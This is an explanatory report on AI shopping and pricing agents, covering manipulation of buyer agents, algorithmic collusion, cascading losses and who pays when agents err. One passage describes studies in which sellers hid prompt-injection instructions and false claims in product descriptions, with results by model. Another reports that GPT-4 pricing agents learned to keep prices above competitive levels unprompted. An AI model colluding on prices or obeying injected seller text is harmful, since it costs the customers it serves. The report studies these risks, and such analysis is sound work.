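Copies of an agent react much more alike than human customers do, so a seller who talks one into a bad purchase may not have to start again with the next. The seller can rent access to the same base model, test hundreds of product descriptions in private and publish only the one that works best. If that description wins five extra orders from every 100 agents, it will win about 50,000 from every million, and the seller pays for the testing only once.

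Besbes and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They randomly picked one of the eight products on a page and showed a seller agent the page and each product's market share. The seller agent then rewrote that product's description, with instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Buyer agents saw the page 200 times with the old description and 200 times with the new one. The product's share of orders rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

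The effect varied widely around those averages. In three-quarters of the combinations of model and product category, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the effect was sometimes very large. A phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. A seller with many products could try new descriptions for all of them and keep the ones that worked.

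The rewriting may have been harmless, since a clearer description could help an agent find what its user wants. If all eight sellers improve their descriptions, their gains must partly cancel out, because their shares always add up to 100%. The danger is that orders start to depend on how well a description suits the model, so that a seller gains more from testing its wording than from improving its mousepads.

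Bansal and colleagues tested dishonest methods. Some businesses in their market claimed false awards, invented happy customers or spread fear about competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions in their descriptions. The results depended heavily on the model.

| Buyer agent's model | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect |
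| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect, except from the stronger hidden instructions in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Hidden instructions often captured all payments, and ordinary persuasion also worked |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | As for GPT-4o, and especially vulnerable to false awards and invented popularity |

Another small model, Qwen3-14B, rarely paid the manipulative businesses, but only because it struggled to complete payments at all.

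This is good evidence that some models resist the tricks in the study, but weaker evidence that they are safe. The researchers tested a fixed set of tricks, whereas a fraudster would keep changing the text until something worked. The fraudster might need to fool only one popular model, because the same text could then work on every agent that runs on it. If the model's developer fixed the weakness, the fix would also reach all of those agents.

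Sales text written to influence one model may also work on others. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measured the influence of sellers' cues on buying agents as the price change that would have the same effect. The agents responded to only some cues, and these were partly the same across models. Their responses differed somewhat from people's, so rules written to protect people from misleading advertising may miss some wording that works on agents.

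### What could make agents differ

Most of these experiments gave every agent the same instructions. Real customers want different things, so agents that know their users may choose differently even if they run on the same model.

The best evidence for this comes from *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that the agents' results varied more than those of people who bargained with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that all the agents used the same model, so the differences came from the people, and the agents made them larger.

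This is a strong objection to the idea that agents on one model will all strike the same deal, but customers who get different deals can still share a loss. Suppose four customers' agents would pay $560, $580, $620 and $640 for the same television, and a model update makes each agent pay 2% more. The prices are still as varied as before, but all four customers have lost money for the same reason. To find such a loss, researchers would have to change the model while keeping the customers' instructions fixed.

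Many shoppers will also write much less than the participants in such an experiment. A request for "a gaming television under $600" leaves most of the decision to the model and the default prompt. Memory could supply some of the missing detail. An agent that has seen a customer return two large televisions, for example, may suggest a smaller one. The agents in ACES had no such history, so the experiment may overstate how alike agents will be once they know their users. But personal details can also help a seller guess what a customer would pay, as Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment showed.

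Differences between models also limit the damage. An update to one model can shift only the orders placed through it, and the three models in ACES often disagreed about which product to buy. This protection is weak when one agent dominates, as Muse did on Forter's network in late 2026.

In ACES, newer models also made fewer mistakes than their predecessors on simple tasks with one clearly best product. The position effects remained, and they matter most when several products are about equally good. A wrong choice then does the buyer little harm, but it can still determine which sellers get the orders.

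People also herd, favouring products at the top of a page and trusting a shop's recommendations. The agents in ACES reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers typically do. A fair test would therefore compare agents with real shoppers rather than with perfectly independent ones, but Besbes and colleagues did not include a human group.

Existing evidence suggests that agents are more alike than people are. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* cites early studies in which language models made more uniform choices than humans, though it describes the effect on total demand as underexplored. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which different models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Creative work differs greatly from buying toothpaste, where price and ratings give everyone good reasons to choose the same product.

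Agents' choices can change together much faster than people's. A fashion usually takes weeks or months to spread among people, while a company can replace the model behind its shopping agent overnight. Researchers could measure how alike agents' choices are by showing the same product pages to a thousand people and to agents given those people's instructions. Repeating the test with the agents after the next model update would show how much their choices shift together.

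## How agents' reactions to one another move prices and spread losses

In the experiments so far, one deal rarely affected the price of the next. In a real market, sellers watch each other's prices and adjust their own. These reactions can drive a price far above what any seller intended, or keep prices high for years even if the sellers never agreed to do so. Losses can spread too, for example when a shop that loses money on faulty orders cannot pay its suppliers.

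### The $23 million book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies for over a week and worked out the rules behind them.

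Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, so that its copy was slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27%. At that rate, a price doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.268, or about 2.9 rounds. The two rules fit Eisen's figures almost perfectly. On the second day he saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring that to within $100 of the peak, $23,698,655.93. Starting from an ordinary price of $135, the same rules would need 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

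Profnath's rule makes sense because the cheapest copy usually sells first. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book. It had a better record with customers, so it could list a copy at a higher price, wait for an order and then buy profnath's copy to fill it.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Neither program had a check for absurd prices, but correcting one price was enough to bring both down.

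The spiral probably cost very little. Eisen doesn't mention anyone buying the book at those prices, and a reader could still get a used copy for $35.54. The damage would have been greater if the sellers had held the only stock of something people needed that week, or if a buyer's software had been set to pay any price.

Any two sellers who set their prices as multiples of each other's can produce such a spiral if the product of the two multipliers is above 1. If it is below 1, prices fall. For example, if each seller undercuts the other by 1%, the price drops by about 2% a round until one reaches its costs and stops. This is ordinary competition, and automatic pricing usually helps buyers when it works that way.

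An agent that runs on a language model would probably not price a textbook at $23 million, because it has information about what books normally cost, but it might miss a slow rise. If seller agents judge a fair price mainly by what their rivals charge, they could treat a 2% increase as normal every week, and the price would be 2.8 times as high after a year. Language models' answers are also somewhat random, which would make a spiral less regular than the one Eisen saw and harder for an outsider to recognise.

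Buyers' mandates limit the damage, because an agent that may spend up to $600 on a television stops buying once every suitable model costs more. But the limit works only if it is close to the normal price. If a customer set a high limit so that her agent wouldn't keep asking for permission, the agent would keep buying for longer as prices rose, and she would pay more.

### High prices without an agreement

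Tacit collusion happens when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, because each expects that a price cut would make the others retaliate. A small model shows why this can pay. Suppose shops A and B each sell a brand of headphones that costs them $100 to supply. In each round, 100 shoppers buy A's brand, buy B's or buy neither. The logit model, which Besbes and colleagues used for positions on a page, also works for prices. The share of shoppers who choose A is

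e^((200 − A's price)/25) ÷ [1 + e^((200 − A's price)/25) + e^((200 − B's price)/25)].

The 200 is what the headphones are worth to a typical shopper, and the 25 represents how much shoppers' tastes differ. The 1 in the denominator represents the choice to buy neither.

| | A's price | B's price | A's sales | B's sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $147 | $147 | 47 | 47 | $2,220 | $2,220 |
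| Both charge a high price | $192 | $192 | 37 | 37 | $3,370 | $3,370 |
| A undercuts B | $166 | $192 | 62 | 22 | $4,100 | $2,020 |

If both shops charge $192, A can earn an extra $730 in one round by cutting its price to $166. If B responds by dropping to $147 and A has to follow, A then earns $1,150 less per round than it did at $192, so one round at the lower price more than cancels the gain. A shop that thinks ahead may therefore keep its price at $192, even without communicating with the other shop.

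Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn this for themselves. They simulated a market with logit demand and constant costs, in which the programs used a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, and after each round it updates the score of the price it has just used:

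new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round).

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the best score but sometimes tries another at random. Because each situation includes the prices from the previous round, the program can learn to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price.

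The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. When one of them cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs or demand, and several kinds of uncertainty.

Prices above the competitive level don't prove collusion by themselves, since a program might be bad at competing. The best evidence against this explanation is that the programs punish a rival's price cut by starting a short price war and then ending it. There would be no reason for a program that had never learned to compete to behave this way.

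The programs' slow learning is a bigger problem. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, and no shop could experiment on its customers for that long. A shop could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learned there might not work against real rivals whose programs had trained differently.

Language models could remove this obstacle because they have learned something about pricing before the first round. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into a similar simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and profits, kept notes for itself and set a price for the next round. The instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents still reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

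Small changes to the instructions made a large difference to how high prices went. If many merchants use the same pricing service, one harmless-looking sentence in its default prompt could raise prices in all their shops. But better wording might also be an easy way to lower them.

The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war, as in the headphone example. But a language model's written reasons do not always match what drives its choices. More convincing evidence comes from changing a rival's price, or the agent's notes, and seeing how the agent's next price changes.

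Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI agents, reviews a 2024 experiment in which language-model agents represented firms that sold several products. The firms competed in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to sell and the price depends on the total. Agents with a lasting memory came to specialise in different products without communicating directly. A buyer would then find only one serious seller of each product, even if the market appeared to have several competitors.

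*Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of buyer agents. Suppose a platform earns more commission on expensive lamps and learns to put them in the top row. Sellers learn that agents will still buy a top-row lamp after a price increase. Neither the platform nor the sellers need to know what the others are doing. The bias toward the top row can be large. In the ACES experiment, a place there affected GPT-4.1 about as much as halving the price.

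#### How far the results apply to real shops

All these experiments took place in simulated markets, where collusion is easier than in most real ones. The sellers and rules in a simulation usually stay the same, so a program has time to learn how its rivals respond. In a real market, high prices attract new sellers who have not learned to avoid a price war, and shoppers can wait for a sale or buy something else. GPT-4 is several generations old by late 2026, and its training data may have included research on this kind of market, which would make collusion look easier than it is in unfamiliar settings.

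Buyer agents could push prices up or down. When they can check 50 shops in a few seconds, a shop that cuts its price wins more customers. But seller agents can react just as fast. In the headphone example, A gains $730 if B takes a full round to notice A's price cut, but only about $73 if B notices after a tenth of a round and the price war starts sooner. A then has much less reason to cut its price. Buyer agents that take the first offer they receive make price cuts even less useful.

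Outside the laboratory, the wider margins at German petrol stations suggest that older pricing software could already keep prices high. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study that found automatic pricing programs were widespread on Amazon, so programs already set many prices in response to other programs. Researchers could test whether language models affect prices by comparing product categories where sellers adopt agents early with similar categories where they adopt them late.

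Tacit collusion causes a systematic loss even without a collapse. In the headphone example, 73 of the 100 shoppers still buy, and each pays $45 more than under competition. Another 21 would have bought at the competitive price of $147 but go without. A customer whose agent bargains badly can switch to a better one, but switching doesn't help here because both shops charge $192. People who shop for themselves also pay that price.

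### When one loss causes another

A loss spreads when it makes somebody else lose money. Suppose every dollar lost causes R dollars of further losses, each of those dollars causes R more, and so on. If R is less than 1, an initial loss of L grows to

L × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = L ÷ (1 − R).

With R = 0.5, a loss of $1 million grows to $2 million. With R = 0.9, it grows to $10 million, and raising R to just 0.95 doubles that to $20 million. If R reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and losses keep growing until something stops them. These figures are illustrative because R has no established value for purchases by AI agents.

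The time between rounds matters as much as R. With R = 0.9, losses take 22 rounds to reach 90% of their final total. If each round takes a month, because suppliers usually wait 30 days for payment, people have nearly two years to break the chain, but they have less than half a minute if each round takes a second.

Overpayments mostly don't belong in L because they only move money to the seller, whereas with wasted goods, broken contracts and bankruptcies, the loser loses more than others gain.

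#### Stock and supplier orders

A short burst of mistaken orders can look like a lasting rise in demand. Suppose a shop sells 100 heaters a week and aims to start each week with two weeks' stock, so it normally holds 200 and reorders 100. One week a fault makes agents order too many, and the shop sells 150, leaving 50. If it expects sales to stay at 150, it wants to start the next week with 300, so it orders 250. A 50% rise in sales has then increased the shop's orders to the manufacturer by 150%.

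The following week, sales return to 100 and customers send back the 50 extra heaters. The shop has 250 in stock, more than the 200 it now wants, so it orders none. The manufacturer had no part in the original purchases, but it may have paid for overtime and extra parts just before the shop stopped ordering. Supply-chain researchers call this growth in order swings the bullwhip effect.

This can happen without AI, and a sensible manager would check whether 50 sudden sales were genuine before ordering more. The risk grows if the shop's own agent reorders automatically without being told that the sales came from a fault. It also grows if the same fault hits many shops, because the manufacturer then cannot offset one customer's orders against another's.

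#### Household credit

A household with savings can cover the cost of a second television until the refund arrives, but one near its credit limit may miss a rent or loan payment, which harms the landlord or lender. Losses could grow faster if agents can borrow as well as spend. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale.

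An agent that must keep a customer's current account above zero might take out a short-term loan to pay for a mistaken order, then a second loan to repay the first. This could badly harm the customer, but it would threaten a lender only if it happened to many households.

#### Chargebacks

A chargeback reverses a card payment after a customer disputes it. If a faulty agent places thousands of orders that people did not want, the disputes will reach the shops at about the same time. A shop with $100,000 in monthly sales and $5,000 in monthly profit would lose two months' profit if customers disputed 10% of one month's sales and it could not get the goods back.

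The company that processes the shop's card payments is also at risk, because it may have to refund customers if the shop goes bankrupt. It can protect itself by holding back part of the shop's income, but this leaves the shop with even less money to pay suppliers. This precaution makes sense for each payment company, but if many took it at once, they could push sound shops into bankruptcy.

#### Bank deposits

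Agents that constantly move savings to the best interest rate could drain a sound bank of cash, as Hammond and colleagues' "hyper-switching" example suggests. Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits and $10 million in cash, with the rest in bonds and long-term loans. If agents move $20 million out in one morning, the bank has to find another $10 million the same day. If a quick sale brings in only 95% of what its bonds are worth, it must sell about $10.5 million of them and lose about $500,000. Other banks may hold the same bonds, and large enough sales would lower the value of those holdings too.

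Deposit insurance calms people who fear for their savings, but it does not stop an agent from moving money to get a higher rate. The money usually goes to another bank, though, which could lend it back to the one that is short of cash. Central banks can also lend to the bank that is short. These loans help only if they arrive before that bank has to sell assets.

### What the flash crash suggests

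The best-known example of programs spreading losses in finance is the American flash crash of 6 May 2010. The two main American market regulators investigated it together, and their final report is dated 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

The report traced the crash to an investor who wanted protection against a fall in share prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that quotes the report's summary, puts the trade at $4.1 billion. The investor's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

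High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new long-term buyers. The program's volume-based rule seems cautious, because it sells more only when the market is busy, but here it made the program sell faster.

The multiplier formula helps to explain the danger. Suppose other activity produces B trades a minute, and each contract that the program sells leads to k trades in the following minute, including resales. Then

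volume this minute = B + 0.09 × k × volume last minute.

Here R is 0.09 × k and measures the growth of trading rather than of losses. With k = 5, R is 0.45 and volume settles at about 1.8 times B. With k = 10, R is 0.9 and volume grows towards ten times B. With k = 12, R is above 1 and volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The values of k are invented, but they show how a fixed rule that is harmless in a calm market can become dangerous when the market is nervous.

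Many traders then withdrew, leaving few buyers near normal prices. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that some securities traded at absurd prices as a result. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, recovered quickly and ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The crash is good evidence that programs can damage a market while following their instructions exactly. The seller's program did what its owner had asked, and the other traders had sensible reasons to resell or withdraw. A review of each program alone might have found nothing wrong.

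Shopping differs from investing in ways that make such a collapse much less likely. Investors often use leverage, meaning they invest borrowed money. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $10 of her own money and $90 of borrowed money, and her lender limits her holdings to ten times her own money. If the shares fall by 5%, she has $5 of her own money left and may hold only $50 of shares. She must sell $45 of her remaining $95, almost half her shares. If many investors are in her position, their sales lower the price again.

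A fall in share prices can force investors to sell more shares, but someone whose agent has paid too much for a television doesn't have to sell anything. A rise in shop prices also tends to make shoppers buy less, which pushes prices back down. Because deliveries take time, a shop that notices a thousand strange orders in the morning can cancel most of them before they ship. Most shops can also refuse to sell at an absurd price.

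This objection largely defeats the idea of a flash crash in television prices, but it is much weaker for bank deposits. Banks are leveraged too, and fast withdrawals can force them to sell assets at a bad price. Agents that trade shares or lend money would bring the same dangers, even if their owners first used them for shopping.

Chargebacks are a less serious threat. They take weeks, which gives shops and payment companies time to sort out honest disputes, but small shops have thin margins and may have to pay suppliers before the money comes back. Stock and supplier orders take even longer, but shortages could do harm within days when a product is seasonal or perishable, or when people cannot safely wait for it, as with heaters in a cold week.

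Household credit falls somewhere in between. Families borrow, but banks seldom demand full repayment of a card balance because of one bad purchase. The risk would rise if agents could take out loans without asking their users.

### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial authorities now take these risks seriously, but most of their statements concern what could happen as agents spread. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The committee, which watches for threats to Britain's financial system, saw little sign that firms used such AI for core decisions about lending, insurance or trading. Firms thought the systems' behaviour was still too hard to predict and explain.

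The committee nevertheless judged that the risk was likely to grow, possibly quickly. Its main argument is that a firm that uses agents keeps the savings, while other people may bear some of the costs, such as losses from more payment fraud or sharper market movements. Each firm could therefore adopt agents faster than is good for the system as a whole, even if it manages its own risks well. The argument is strong in theory, but it does not show how large those costs would be.

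In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that react in the same way to the same prompts or events could amplify volatility when markets are under stress (Breeden, 2026). But she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that shoppers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations. Shared models are one reason to expect similar reactions, but the speech includes no measurements of how similarly trading agents behave.

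In the Bank's November assessment, the committee warned that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every system worked as intended. The committee still considered the use of agents in critical financial functions to be limited.

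On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that agents could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also warned about traders relying on a few models with overlapping training data. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, raised concerns about market and cyber risks from AI. These are informed judgements about what could plausibly happen, and neither official described a bank run that agents had caused.

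Surveys give firmer evidence about how far firms have gone. The Bank and the FCA published one in October 2026, and Business Quarter reported its results on agents:

| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm could appear in more than one row. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed results come from 105 firms and describe only those that took part. The results also count firms rather than money or decisions. A large bank that uses an agent to sort emails and a small fund that uses one to trade could both report having an agent, but the risks are very different.

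Breeden noted that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. The 12 practices cover matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter. They could reduce failures within each firm, but they do much less to show whether agents at different firms would all sell the same bond or leave the same bank on the same morning.

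Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank replied that it was already running tests, with a focus on herding, in which traders copy each other or react alike. In Project Logos, it works with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project simulates a market in which language-model agents manage investments, and researchers look for which features of the agents' design lead to herding.

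Such tests can show whether changing the model or instructions makes agents sell together. They are less useful for predicting the size of a real crisis, which depends on how much money agents control, how much of it is borrowed and whether people step in. For deposits, a useful first step would be to record how many transfers agents start and how quickly they respond to a change in interest rates. Some financial institutions already restrict outside software's access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter, so the number of transfers may stay low for a while.

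## Who pays for losses and what limits them

When an agent's purchase goes wrong, the customer, the shop, the card issuer, the company that provides the agent or an insurer ends up paying. Legally, who pays depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment. That is easy to decide when a thief uses a stolen card, but harder when the customer gave the agent her card.

### When a payment counts as unauthorised

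Two federal regulations cover most household payments in the United States. Regulation E applies to electronic payments from bank accounts, including debit cards, and Regulation Z applies to credit cards. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, examines how each might apply to agents.

Under Regulation E, a customer who reports an unauthorised payment within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit is $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. To avoid a refund, the bank has to prove that she authorised the payment. But these limits may not protect her if she gave her card or login to another person, who then did more than she allowed. If the law treats an AI agent like that person, she may have to bear the whole loss when it ignores her $600 spending limit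 and spends $900. She can avoid liability for later payments by telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission.

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss to $50, unless the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority means the cardholder's own behaviour made it look as if she had given permission. The association considers it unclear, at best, whether connecting a card to an agent creates apparent authority. American courts had not yet applied the law of human agents to autonomous AI systems by October 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

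The table applies these rules to a customer who wants a television for no more than $600. It gives likely outcomes, since few of them are settled law.

| What the agent does | Did she authorise the payment? | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $900 | Disputed | The customer, the card issuer or the shop |
| Buys the wrong television for $550 | Probably | The customer, unless the shop takes it back |
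| Pays a fake shop by card | Probably, but nothing arrives | The fake shop's payment company, if the shop has vanished |
| Pays $561 when a better agent would have paid $550 | Yes | The customer |

In the first case, the shop may have to pay through a chargeback. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the loss can pass to the merchant unless it has enough evidence that the customer properly authorised the payment. A shop that shipped a $900 television in good faith may have no record of the $600 limit. The firm expects merchants to keep using fraud controls that block agents until there is an accepted form of proof. The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol, AP2, could supply that proof, but AP2 offers them as evidence for payment networks, which still have to decide who pays.

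In the third case, the customer can get her money back because the card networks' own rules go further than federal law. They cover counterfeits and goods that never arrive, and they remove all liability for unauthorised payments. These protections may not exist on newer payment networks, such as those that use digital tokens. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents will choose such networks because they are cheaper. If a shop offered 2% off for paying in tokens, an agent looking for the lowest price might save its customer $11 on a $550 television but give up her right to dispute the charge.

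Fraudsters could also provide the agent. Payment Expert (2026) quotes an industry specialist, Simcox, who expects fraudsters to run agent platforms and abuse the authorisation people give them. Regulation E might protect a victim of this fraud better than someone whose genuine agent sends a bank payment to a fake shop, because the exception for lending a card does not apply when somebody obtains the card through fraud.

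A customer whose AI agent merely makes a bad bargain has no clear legal remedy. Most American states have adopted a law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews its terms. A human buying agent owes the customer loyalty and care, and could face legal action for taking a secret commission from the shop, but it is unclear whether software owes the same duties. Consumer law might help if the provider hid such a commission, but not if the software only negotiated badly, because that isn't deception.

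#### Britain and the European Union

British and EU payment laws also protect customers mainly against payments they did not authorise. A customer normally bears at most £35 of such a loss in Britain and €50 in the EU, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Neither limit determines whether a purchase that her agent got wrong counts as authorised.

Britain goes further for victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most of these victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. There is no guidance on how regulators would treat an agent that exceeds its limit, but Freshfields (2026), a law firm, suggests that this approach might indicate what they would do. The analogy fits an agent that pays a fake shop better than one that buys the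 wrong television, because buying the wrong television involves no fraud.

The EU also requires strong authentication for many online payments, which usually ties the customer's approval to a particular amount and payee. According to *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, an article by the consultancy Reply, an autonomous purchase must either meet that condition or run under a mandate the customer approved in advance. If the agent is free to choose any shop, the payee is not yet known when the customer gives it the task. Strict rules therefore make some mistakes less likely but also make the agent less useful.

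One EU rule comes closer to addressing overspending. If a customer lets a merchant collect payments without fixing the amount, she can claim a refund of a charge higher than she could reasonably have expected. A €400 grocery bill might qualify if she usually spends €80, but a 2% overpayment would not.

### The American Express promise

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover agents' errors. Fortune (2026) noted that few people were using agents to buy things yet. The system for registering agents was still under development.

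The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are much narrower than the headline. They cover only purchases that registered agents make with U.S. credit cards issued by the company's own bank, and the agent must have sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. If the purchase differs from that record, the customer must try to return it before the company covers the full price and other reasonable costs.

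A customer's claim may fail if her request was subjective, such as for the "best" or a "really nice" product. If she asked for a 55-inch television under $600 and got a 43-inch one, she would have a strong claim, but she might have none if she asked for the best gaming television under $600. She also gets no compensation if her agent paid $561 for the right model when it could have paid $550, because the agent followed her recorded instructions.

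These conditions make sense for a guarantor. Luke Gebb, who leads innovation at American Express, told Tearsheet that the company treats a customer's intent as structured information that its system can check and enforce. But a customer who has to describe the television more exactly must do more of the shopping herself.

### The six banks' principles

In September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The paper criticizes the "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" when purchases go wrong, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The banks also object that disputes leave out some of the companies involved. A traditional card dispute has no obvious place for an agent's developer.

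Six banks propose that whoever introduced the risk or error should bear the loss, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a report in Greek. If an update makes agents order two televisions instead of one, the agents' provider would pay. If a shop hides instructions in its product page, the shop would pay. This is a fair starting point, and it gives the company that can fix a problem a reason to fix it. It also suits the banks, which often have to handle payment disputes that others caused.

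Many losses have more than one cause, though. Suppose a customer writes a vague request, the agent misreads it and the shop's page exaggerates what the television can do. To help sort out such disputes, the banks want an auditable record of the customer's instructions, the authority she gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). The record would show what each party did, but they could still disagree about how to divide the loss.

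The banks also warn that an agent's provider might favour products that pay it higher commissions or take less computing to find. They want agents to disclose which choices are sponsored and how they make decisions. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reported that the banks plan to discuss their proposals with policymakers. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. A paper on how to apply them is due next, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

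### Too small to claim, too large to cover

Even a clear right to a refund does little for a customer who has lost $2. If a complaint takes 20 minutes, winning it pays her $6 an hour, and she first has to notice that she overpaid. So she has good reason to do nothing, even if the total loss across all users is large. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that agents bargain well.

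Customers could in principle share the cost of one lawsuit, but the Consumer Bankers Association notes that most providers of online tools use arbitration clauses that restrict group claims. People at its 2025 symposium also doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims alone. A regulator could instead test a few thousand purchases and order automatic refunds. That would work best if the provider had kept records of what its agents paid and which offers they rejected.

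When failures are correlated, many buyers claim at once. Suppose a guarantor covers a million purchases of $100 each and expects 1% to fail, at a cost of $1 million. If a bad update makes 20% of them fail, it owes $20 million. If each claim takes 15 minutes to check, 1,250 people would need a 40-hour week to check all 200,000.

At today's scale, a large card company could survive paying for losses its agent causes, but a start-up might not. If a start-up has $5 million and its agent costs a million users $50 each, they can recover at most 10% of their losses from it, even if it legally owes them the full $50 million.

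A guarantor can protect itself by limiting its total payout, buying its own insurance or charging more to cover agents that share a popular model. American Express reserves the right to change its terms and to suspend or limit agent purchases at any time. Suspending a faulty agent would stop claims over its purchases from growing. But if several card companies suspended all agents on Black Friday, shops would lose legitimate orders too.

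### Who should pay

GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility, but that a practical way to prove an agent's authority is missing. The foundation has an interest in this conclusion because it works on identity systems. Better proof would resolve many disputes over stolen accounts and broken limits. It would not help much in the bargaining case, where everyone agrees that the customer gave permission.

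UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, found it unclear how existing liability principles apply to agents. Retailers seem divided. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reported on a survey of 100 senior staff at British online retailers. When asked who would be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent, 24% said it would depend.

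The strongest argument for making the agent's provider pay for losses is that the provider can often prevent them. Suppose a fault costs users $1 million a year and would cost $300,000 to fix. A provider that bears none of the loss may leave the fault alone, but one that must refund its users would save $700,000 in the first year by fixing it. Liability rules can therefore make failures less likely as well as decide who pays for them.

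Refunds can make customers careless, since someone who expects one has less reason to write a clear request or check an order. Providers would pass some of the cost on through higher prices. Many providers also rent their base model from another company, so they could have to pay for a flaw they cannot fix. The law firm Pinsent Masons recommends contracts that set out how companies share such losses and that take account of how models behave.

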